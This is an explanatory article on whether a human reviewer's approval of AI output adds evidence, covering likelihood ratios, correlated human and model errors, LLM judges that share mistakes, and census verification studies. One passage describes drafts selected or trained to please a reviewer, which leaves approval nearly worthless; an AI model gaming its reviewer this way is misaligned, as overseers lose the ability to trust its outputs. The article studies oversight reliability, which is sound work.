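# Does a human reviewer add independent evidence or repeat the model?

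## When does a reviewer's approval count as evidence?

In human review of AI, a person checks a model's output before anyone relies on it. The reviewer, called a validator in some fields, may approve the output, correct it or reject it. For example, a model labels a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and a doctor looks at the image and the label, agrees, and signs. The patient's file now holds two endorsements of one finding, and most people would read them as two separate reasons to believe it.

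The doctor's signature adds a good deal to the label as evidence of pneumonia if the doctor would probably have noticed a wrong label, but adds nothing if the doctor would have signed anyway. The file does not record what the doctor would have done if the label had been wrong.

### The likelihood ratio of an approval

Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about how evidence should change a probability, makes this exact. It is simplest in odds. The odds that an output is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a model that is right 90% of the time starts at 9 to 1. When a reviewer approves the output, the odds change like this:

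odds after approval = odds before × P(reviewer approves | output right) ÷ P(reviewer approves | output wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last two terms form the likelihood ratio of an approval, which is the rate at which the reviewer approves right outputs divided by the rate at which they approve wrong ones.

Suppose the model produces 1,000 outputs, 900 right and 100 wrong. One reviewer approves 90% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. The ratio of those rates is 3, so approval raises the odds that an output is right from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1. This reviewer passes 810 right outputs and 30 wrong ones, so about 96% of the approved outputs are right. Another reviewer approves 95% of both kinds, passing 855 right outputs and 95 wrong ones. The ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

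Ranking these two reviewers by how often they agree with the model would put the useless one first, because the useless reviewer approves 950 outputs in 1,000 and the useful one approves 840. The useful reviewer rejects 90 right outputs and 70 wrong ones, so an output they reject is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The sensible response to a rejection is therefore usually to check the output again.

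*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among its outputs and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. If every output they did not flag counts as approved, they approved 90% of the correct outputs and 56% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.6. Approval would then raise the odds that an output is correct from 9 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own mistakes, so this ratio may not apply outside the experiment. The result does show that qualified people who are told to check can add real evidence, but much less than a full second opinion would.

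The approvals alone are not enough to calculate the ratio. The calculation also requires the correct answers, established independently of both the model and the reviewer.

### Goldman's follower, and the replies

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He worried that the larger group might be a guru with slavish followers. If a thousand disciples believe whatever the guru believes, someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the disciples.

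The argument runs on likelihood ratios. Call the first speaker X, the second Y and the claim H. X's belief is worth P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false). Learning that Y believes H too multiplies this by a second fraction:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)

For a blind follower, both of these probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y drops out of the calculation. Goldman then noticed that the fraction is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y is just as likely to follow when X is wrong as when X is right. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If X is the model and Y is the reviewer, the second fraction is the likelihood ratio of an approval. The reviewer who passed 95% of everything is a non-discriminating reflector of the model.

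Y's agreement with X adds evidence for a claim H only if Y has a way to notice a falsehood that X missed. Goldman described two ways this can happen. Y may reach H without relying on X, as a second eyewitness would, or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. Goldman also argued against presuming independence without evidence of it, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third party.

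David Coady objected that followers' agreement can count as evidence because of whom they choose to follow. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) cites his example of sensible people who repeat a forecaster's prediction of a cold day. They may know little about weather, but they know the forecaster's record, so their trust is a reason to trust the forecast. Coady calls this ability to tell who the experts are meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), in a review that shares the title of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues deserve trust.

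In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), a chapter of the collection *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey distinguishes parroting a source from relying on it autonomously, which involves assessing its reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing its claims with what one already believes. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with a food laboratory. Catarina tests a pizza and finds gluten. Abigail, also a food analyst, did not see the test and believes the result wholly on Catarina's word, but she would have questioned a report that clashed with what she knows about food analysis. On Lackey's view, Abigail's agreement therefore still counts as evidence. Lackey grants that someone who parrots a source adds nothing, but she attributes this to their irrationality, not their dependence.

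Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, sorts these cases by whether the second person was bound in advance to agree. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam and then double-checks it. If his double-checking never changes an answer, his agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. If he has a 50% chance of catching a mistake when there is one, his agreement is some evidence. Assuming he never changes a right answer to a wrong one, he endorses all of Beth's right answers and half her wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

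Barnett's treatment of Coady's kind of case matters more for AI. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but has satisfied himself that she is good at logic. His assessment is a reason to trust Beth, but his copying adds nothing to it, since the reason would be the same if he had fallen ill and missed the exam. Likewise, a radiologist who tests a model thoroughly and decides to follow it has produced evidence about the model, but only once. A thousand later signatures, each given because the model is generally good, don't help distinguish the right outputs from the wrong ones. And if a hospital has already measured the model's accuracy at 90%, the starting odds of 9 to 1 probably include most of what the radiologist's confidence could contribute.

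Goldman's condition therefore still holds, and an approval counts as evidence only if it is more likely when the output is right than when it is wrong. Coady and Lackey are right that relying on someone else does not by itself violate this condition. A reviewer may start from the model's answer, or even adopt it entirely, and still be someone who would have rejected a bad one.

### Conditional independence and how reviewers lose it

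Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?* that two opinions can be independent even when one helps to predict the other. If two jurors are competent, a "guilty" from one makes a "guilty" from the other more likely, because both respond to what the defendant did. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two times in three, even if they have never met.

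The useful notion is conditional independence, which means that once the truth is known, one party's answer gives no further information about the other's. If two jurors' answers are conditionally independent, then among innocent defendants, a mistaken "guilty" from the first juror does not make the same mistake more likely from the second.

Suppose a radiologist working alone reports disease in 90% of diseased scans and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the radiologist and the model are conditionally independent, the ratio is still 3 on scans the model has labelled as diseased, so the radiologist's agreement multiplies the odds of disease by 3. Now suppose the healthy scans that mislead the model also look diseased to people, and the radiologist reports disease in 80% of them. With the 90% unchanged, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the radiologist's solo record greatly overstates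 how much evidence the agreement adds. Goldman noted that an approval doesn't need full conditional independence to add some evidence, because partial independence is enough.

A reviewer's judgment can depend on the model's in several ways. One is exposure, where the reviewer sees the model's answer before judging. For example, two people guess the weight of a suitcase. The second hears the first say "twenty kilos" and guesses nineteen, but might have guessed fourteen otherwise.

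Two parties can make the same errors without communicating if they use the same information or find the same cases hard. For example, two drivers might take the same wrong turning because they bought the same out-of-date map. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, sunshine makes every juror in a courtroom more lenient, so the jurors go wrong together even though each thinks alone. Barnett answers Lackey with an extreme case in which millions of people sex a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that, by stipulation, nobody misapplies. All of them are rational and none has copied anyone, yet their unanimous verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's.

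*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. It found that because the judges shared errors, even a unanimous verdict carried only about as much evidence as three and a half independent judges would provide. Model family and prompt style alone did not explain the overlap, which suggests that adding a second model from a different company won't reliably fix the problem.

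Selection, the least obvious route, occurs when somebody chooses an output because it looks right to the reviewer, or trains the model to produce such outputs. Rumours are an everyday example. A rumour that has passed through many people has survived because each of them found it believable, and Coady took that as a point in its favour. Alexandra replies that in a group with shared false beliefs, rumours that fit those beliefs spread whether or not they are true, as the blood libel did among anti-Semitic populations in medieval Europe. The next hearer who finds such a rumour plausible is applying a test it has already passed. Alexandra also cites research on workplace rumours, which tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate. Their hearers have a stake in the facts, and some know them first-hand. So selection can help when it favours true claims, but it does harm when it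 favours what people like to believe.

Selecting drafts to suit a reviewer can make the reviewer's approval almost useless as evidence. The reviewer in the earlier example approves 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, which gives approval a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that the model writes ten drafts for each question, all right or all wrong, and that a program able to predict this reviewer's taste shows a draft the reviewer will approve whenever there is one. If the reviewer's reactions to the ten drafts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of ten wrong drafts would pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. For ten right drafts, it is practically 100%. The likelihood ratio therefore drops to about 1.03, although the reviewer is as careful as before and may not know about the program.

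### Independence, accuracy and authority

A reviewer can be accurate without adding any evidence as a second source, though people who appoint reviewers tend to look for accuracy. In Barnett's example of a noisy copier, Chad rolls a die before each true-or-false question. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is right 90% of the time, Chad is right about 77% of the time. But he agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so his ratio is 1, and someone who already has Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. A weaker student who is right 60% of the time on true statements and false ones alike, and whose mistakes are unrelated to Beth's, has a ratio of 1.5.

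For the reviewer, following can even be the better policy. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, concedes that an expert who simply trusts equally good colleagues is at least as likely to be right as one who decides alone. Deciding alone benefits the people who hear from the whole group. Dellsén proves this by comparing two panels whose members are individually just as inclined to accept a claim. The panels are equally likely to agree when the claim is true, but the members of one influence each other more, so that panel agrees more often overall. All of its extra agreement is therefore on false claims, so a unanimous verdict from the more autonomous panel is stronger evidence that the claim is true. This result holds other things equal, so a more knowledgeable panel can make up for some dependence.

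Dellsén also suggests how an expert can be independent without being stubborn. A patient who asks for a second opinion wants to know what the symptoms and test results support, so the doctor may set the first diagnosis aside when giving that opinion. The doctor can still count the first diagnosis as evidence when privately deciding what to believe.

A reviewer's authority to overrule the model does not appear in Bayes' rule. Approval from a department head who can block any output but blocks none has a likelihood ratio of 1, while approval from an outside checker with no power over the result may have a ratio of 10. Authority and willingness to act do affect whether an error the reviewer notices gets corrected. The experts in *EduPanel* reported clearly lower agreement with outputs containing planted errors than with correct outputs, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the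 AI's output contained a planted error, against 17% where it was correct. *EduPanel* concludes that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating.

A reviewer who sees the answer first can still provide evidence, especially when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone shown 83 and 97 can multiply them. If a reviewer does so and errs once in a hundred times, whether the answer is right or wrong, approval is 99 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. Approval then raises the odds that the answer is right from 9 to 1 to 891 to 1, even if the reviewer could not have found the factors alone. Reviewers can check a written proof in the same way when each step is short enough to verify. Goldman similarly notes that a person who could never repair an air conditioner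 can still tell whether the repair has worked.

Without such a check, hiding the model's answer from the reviewer does little to ensure that their agreement is evidence. A reviewer who cannot judge the question will match the answer by chance, about as often when it is wrong as when it is right. A reviewer who relies on the faulty reference work that caused the model's mistake will repeat the mistake, even without seeing the model's answer.

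## How much does a second opinion add when both make the same mistakes?

How many of the model's errors a reviewer can catch depends on how often the two are wrong on the same items.

### The chance that both are wrong

Let e₁ be the share of items the model gets wrong, and e₂ the share the reviewer gets wrong when working alone. If the two sets of errors overlap only by chance, the share both get wrong is e₁ × e₂.

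To allow for more overlap than that, score each party 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. The covariance of two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the product is 1 only when both parties are wrong, so its average is the chance that both are wrong. The averages of the separate scores are e₁ and e₂. This gives:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + covariance

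A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability e has a standard deviation of √(e(1−e)). Writing φ (phi) for the error correlation, the formula becomes:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂))

If a model is wrong on 10% of items and a reviewer is wrong on 20%, the square root is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. At φ = 0, both are wrong on 2% of items, so the reviewer is also wrong on 20% of the model's errors. At φ = 0.4, both are wrong on 2% + (0.4 × 12%) = 6.8% of items, so the reviewer is also wrong on 68% of the model's errors. The correction rate, which is the share of the model's errors on which the reviewer's own answer is right, falls from 80% to 32%, even though the reviewer's accuracy is 80% in both cases.

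If each question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, and the formula also gives the likelihood ratio of an approval. At φ = 0, the reviewer's own answer matches 80% of the model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. That is a ratio of 4, so agreement raises the odds that the model is right from 9:1 to 36:1. At φ = 0.4, the reviewer matches about 85% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, and agreement raises the odds only to about 11:1. At φ = 0.56, the reviewer matches 87.5% of both, and agreement adds no evidence. With more than two possible answers, shared errors usually weaken the evidence less, because two parties who are both wrong may give different answers, which shows that at least one of them is wrong.

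Overlap of this size occurs in practice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's. In one of them, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions. Across 10,580 judgements, the endoscopists were wrong 23% of the time and the AI 27% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 663 times. Both were wrong 1,371 times, which gives a φ of about 0.36. When the AI was wrong, the endoscopists were also wrong 48% of the time.

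### Why errors coincide without contact

One reason the model and the reviewer make the same mistakes is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all cases are easy and both always get them right, while each gets 40% of the hard half wrong. Each then has an overall error rate of 20%, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 4% of cases. But both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of all cases. The overall correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.25, even though their errors are independent within each half.

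The reviewer's overall accuracy overstates how well they correct the model, because the model makes all its errors on hard cases. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time overall is right only 60% of the time on the cases where the model needs correcting. The effect reverses if the reviewer and the model find different cases hard. If the reviewer's errors all fall in the half that the model always gets right, the two are never wrong on the same case, and φ is −0.25.

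Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs safer by writing several versions of them. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If the programs fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Each program had a different set of tests so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

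Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. Yet two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

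Programmers shared some faults because they had misunderstood the same thing. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch individual slips, so the faults that survive tend to be subtle ones that many people make. If so, checking each party's work separately can make both more accurate while making their remaining errors more similar.

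The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also produced several of the shared faults. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its methods and conclusions in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts and that engineers might need more versions to reach a given standard, but it did not say that multiple versions are useless.

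Testing cannot always show whether two systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The problem is similar but milder for a human reviewing a very accurate model. If the model errs once in 10,000 items, testing the reviewer on 100 of its natural errors requires about a million items with known answers.

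Arguments for pairing people with AI often assume that the two make unrelated errors because the causes differ. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an imperfect AI system can still make laboratories safer, since a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. In Radpour's example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 6% of hazards. If their errors were correlated at φ = 0.4, both would miss about 13%, which is still better than the researcher's 20% but more than double the 6% for independent errors. Tiredness may well affect only humans, but a rested person and a model can both miss an obscure hazard. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind and wants safety tests to measure them, but the paper does not measure them.

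### Language models that err alike

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with the method. Having one model check another is also cheap now. How well either works depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 language models on two sets of difficult test questions. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers built a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More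 accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend also appeared within individual subjects, and question difficulty explained little of it.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

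Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend using a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard covering 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, covering 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate pairs, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared features. Goel and colleagues had used data from the larger leaderboard, so the two studies are not fully independent. Kim and colleagues also found the trend on the smaller leaderboard and in a set of 1,800 pairings of résumés with job descriptions, which provide more separate support. Both studies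 date from 2025, so they cannot show whether the trend continues among the models of late 2026.

Later work has found high correlations without testing whether they rise with ability. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Some correlation is also expected among any forecasters, because an unexpected event surprises all of them.

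Shared difficulty may explain only a small part of the overlap in models' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average φ between their errors was 0.39. Kohli grouped the items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them and simulated models that erred independently within each group. A majority vote of the simulated models was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real models. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten.

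The models instead seemed to share a tendency to label items as contradictions when people did not. "Contradiction" was the correct label for 16.5% of the items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for about half of the confusions on items that all nine models got wrong. However, the items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so grouping items differently could explain more. Kohli also treated the annotators' majority label as correct, so wherever the majority was mistaken, models that answered correctly would appear to share an error.

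### The effective number of opinions

Correlation limits what anyone can gain by adding more opinions. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ (rho). The average of their estimates then has this error variance:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ) ÷ n

With independent errors, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent opinions that would do as well, which is the effective number of opinions:

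effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Opinions consulted | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

If a reviewer's errors and a model's errors have a correlation of 0.4, adding the reviewer raises the effective number of independent opinions from 1 to 1.4, so the reviewer adds less than half as much as an independent one would. At the same correlation, a hundred opinions are worth fewer than three independent ones.

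Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached this kind of result for a decision-maker who consults several experts. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they calculated how uncertain the decision-maker would remain after hearing equally correlated experts, then found how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty. They called the upper limits "remarkably low" and found that the value of each additional source can fall quickly.

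The formula gives Kohli's nine models an effective number of 2.18, which would rise to only about 2.6 however many equally correlated models were added. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. Their majority vote was about as accurate as the best single model (72.0% against 71.8%), and on two other sets of questions it was less accurate.

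A panel can outperform its best member even when its effective number of independent votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every member. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

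The formula describes averaging, and it works best when the judges are about equally accurate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the reduction in the variance of the raw errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. A reviewer and a model often differ greatly in accuracy, and an organisation rarely averages their answers. It usually wants to know how much the reviewer improves its decisions.

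### What the reviewer adds to the model

Decision theory measures this with expected loss, the average cost of the decisions someone makes. The cost might be the number of wrong diagnoses, the money lost on bad loans or the squared error of a forecast. The reviewer's value beyond the model is the fall in expected loss when the decision-maker has the reviewer's answer as well as the model's:

value of reviewer given model = lowest expected loss using the model alone − lowest expected loss using both

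"Lowest" means that the decision-maker uses the answers as well as possible. The value cannot be negative, because they can ignore a useless reviewer.

One common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the true answer. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and large if it was close to 0. Under log loss, the reviewer's value equals the conditional mutual information between the truth and the reviewer's answer, given the model's answer. This measures how much uncertainty about the truth the reviewer removes after the model has answered.

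In the earlier example, the model is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer 20% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. We assume these error rates are the same whichever answer the model gives. After the model has answered, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), the reviewer's answer removes about 0.105 bits of this. When φ = 0.4, it removes about 0.012 bits, roughly a ninth as much, although the reviewer is just as accurate.

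The value of a second opinion also depends on what the decision-maker can do with a disagreement. At φ = 0, the model is right in 69% of disagreements between these two parties, so someone who must choose one of the two answers should always choose the model's. The reviewer then prevents no wrong answers and has no value if loss is measured by the number of wrong answers. The same reviewer becomes useful if the decision-maker can send disputed items to a specialist, because 31% of disputed items contain a model error, compared with 10% of all items.

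*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the reverse quantity, the AI's value beyond what the human already knows, and shows that it can be far smaller or far larger than the AI's value on its own. In its example of a larger value, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, with independent errors. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. Flags from both raise the chance to 83%, enough to change what the doctor does.

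A reviewer can learn a lot from an AI model without adding any evidence to its answer. Imagine that a model draws on 100 pieces of evidence and a reviewer on ten, all of which the model already has. The model's answer reflects 90 pieces that are new to the reviewer, but the reviewer's opinion adds none to the model's. A study showing that doctors improve when they see an AI's advice therefore does not establish that their approval adds evidence to that advice.

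### Counting shared evidence twice

The calculations so far assume that the decision-maker makes the best possible use of both answers, which requires knowing how much they overlap. People often treat overlapping sources as independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. In the two-answer example with φ = 0.4, a manager who overlooks the correlation would expect 2.7% of outputs to be wrong when both parties agree. The true figure is 8.1%.

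Amin and colleagues worked out what happens when the person combining the answers makes this mistake. In their model, the human and the AI each average clues about an unknown quantity, and the loss is the squared error of the final estimate. A source's precision, one divided by the variance of its error, grows with the number of clues it uses. The overlap λ (lambda) is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human knows how precise each source is but assumes that the two share no clues, so the human counts the shared ones twice.

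Write p for the precision of what the human knew beforehand, h for the precision of the human's clues and a for the precision of the AI's clues. The expected losses are:

- human alone: 1 ÷ (p + h)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (p + a)
- human who sees the AI's answer and neglects the overlap: 1 ÷ T + 2λa ÷ T², where T = p + h + a

The term 2λa ÷ T² is the loss that overlap adds. With p = h = 1, a weak AI of precision 0.5 and an overlap of 0.8, the human alone has a loss of 0.50. Seeing the AI's answer raises the loss to 0.528. If the human allowed for the overlap correctly, the loss would instead fall slightly, to about 0.493. The AI's answer contains a little new information, but the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit.

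Amin and colleagues used the three losses to work out who should decide, and the answer depends on the overlap and the strength of the AI. The table gives examples with p = h = 1, so an AI of precision 1 is exactly as good as the human.

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Human with AI | Human with AI, up to precision 1.55 | AI alone |
| Middle (0.67) | Human alone, up to precision 0.68 | Human with AI, from 0.68 to 1.10 | AI alone |
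| High (0.85) | Human alone | Human alone, up to precision 1 | AI alone |

When less than half of the AI's evidence is already familiar to the human, seeing its answer always improves the human's estimate, even with double counting. But if the AI is precise enough, the human's misuse of its answer loses more accuracy than the human's own evidence adds, and the AI does better alone. When the overlap is above one half, a weak AI makes the human's estimate worse. If the overlap is only moderately above one half, the two together still beat either one alone for some range of AI strength. At high overlap, no such range exists, and whichever of the two is better should decide alone. The line between moderate and high overlap depends on how much the human knew beforehand, and is 0.75 when p and h are equal.

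The case for letting the AI decide alone depends entirely on the human failing to allow for the evidence they share with the AI. Experiments with radiologists suggest that experts make this kind of mistake. Amin and colleagues show that a human who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse by seeing the AI's answer, and would always have something to add unless the AI already had all of the human's evidence. They suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, designing displays that separate new information from old, and training AI systems to predict what humans miss. Their thresholds assume that people know exactly how accurate each source is and ignore the overlap completely, but real people may misjudge accuracy or allow for some of the overlap.

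### Errors that offset each other

A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence when their errors are negatively correlated with the model's than when the two are independent. In the running example, a φ of −0.1 means that both are wrong on only 0.8% of items, so the reviewer shares 8% of the model's errors instead of the 20% expected by chance. The likelihood ratio of agreement rises from 4 to almost 10. This can happen when the reviewer is especially good at the cases the model often gets wrong, even if the reviewer makes more mistakes overall.

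Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that negative correlation also helps people who don't know how good an AI is. A scientist can easily get a model's predictions for many experiments and see how they relate to her own, but she has to run the experiments to see how they relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be certain that using the model's predictions will improve her results on average, whatever the model's exact accuracy.

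Their method removes from the AI's forecast everything the human's forecast already predicts. If the AI has a known minimum relationship to the truth, and its errors have zero or negative correlation with the human's, the remainder must point towards the truth on average. Moving her forecast a small step in that direction is then guaranteed to reduce the human's expected squared error. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the overlap is small compared with the AI's minimum accuracy and the human's own uncertainty. Otherwise the remainder might be worthless or point the wrong way, and she cannot tell which.

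The favourable case, in which human and AI errors are negatively correlated, is uncommon. In Byun and Wilder's two sets of forecasts, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.22. They tried prompts that told the model to look for what others had missed, correct likely human errors or argue against the obvious view. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. The task was to predict the results of social science experiments, and combining the two forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best forecast based on the human alone. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models specifically to complement people.

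Even when a human and an AI rarely make the same mistakes, people must still choose the right answer when the two disagree. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision always follows an answer the human and AI share, the pair beats both members only if it is right more often than wrong both when it follows the human against the AI and when it follows the AI against the human. In one of their studies, radiologists diagnosed knee scans with help from a simulated AI. The φ calculated from the published counts is only about 0.04, and both were wrong in just 5% of judgements, so the radiologists could have reached about 95% accuracy by choosing correctly in every disagreement. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer in 238 of 284 cases. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the 80% that the AI achieved alone.

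## What happens when a checker sees the answer first?

Census offices studied this question decades before language models existed. When a census form asks people to describe their work in their own words, a clerk called a coder matches each description to a number on an official list of occupations or industries. Many descriptions are vague, and coders make mistakes. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) reports that error rates of 10% to 20% are not uncommon for occupation and industry. The work is also slow and expensive. Coding Sweden's 1970 census took more than 300 person-years.

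Offices therefore had other people check the first coder's work in one of two ways. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's code and keeps or changes it. In independent verification, at least two people code the same description without seeing each other's codes. The office then compares the codes and chooses one by a rule, typically majority vote. The US Census Bureau did this with three coders per item in 1960. In 1970, American and Swedish census staff saved work by bringing in a third coder only when the first two disagreed.

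Someone who reads a model's answer and clicks "approve" is doing dependent verification, with the model as the first coder.

### The 1965 Swedish census

Statistics Sweden took dependent verification more or less for granted until American results raised doubts about it. In 1967, the office examined how well the method had worked in its 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders, each working alone, recoded a sample of forms that had already been coded and checked. If at least two of the three agreed, their code became the reference. If all three differed, an expert decided. The researchers then compared the reference with the original coder's code and with the code that remained after checking.

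The table gives the results from one part of the sample for an easy variable and a harder one.

| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Items compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before checking | 19 (1.6%) | 80 (14.6%) |
| Wrong after checking | 9 | 53 |
| Errors removed | 53% | 34% |

Checkers removed a smaller share of the errors in industry codes, which had far more errors. If every change they made to an industry code replaced a wrong code with the right one, they approved 100% of the right codes and 66% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Their approval would then have raised the odds that an industry code was right from about 6 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

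Lyberg reports that Statistics Sweden often used a rule of thumb that 50% of wrong codes go uncorrected in dependent verification, where the checker sees the original code. More than two decades later, in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) found that 50% or more went uncorrected in their own coding experiments. They also found that workers checking lists of homes for a survey added only 81% of the homes missing from the list.

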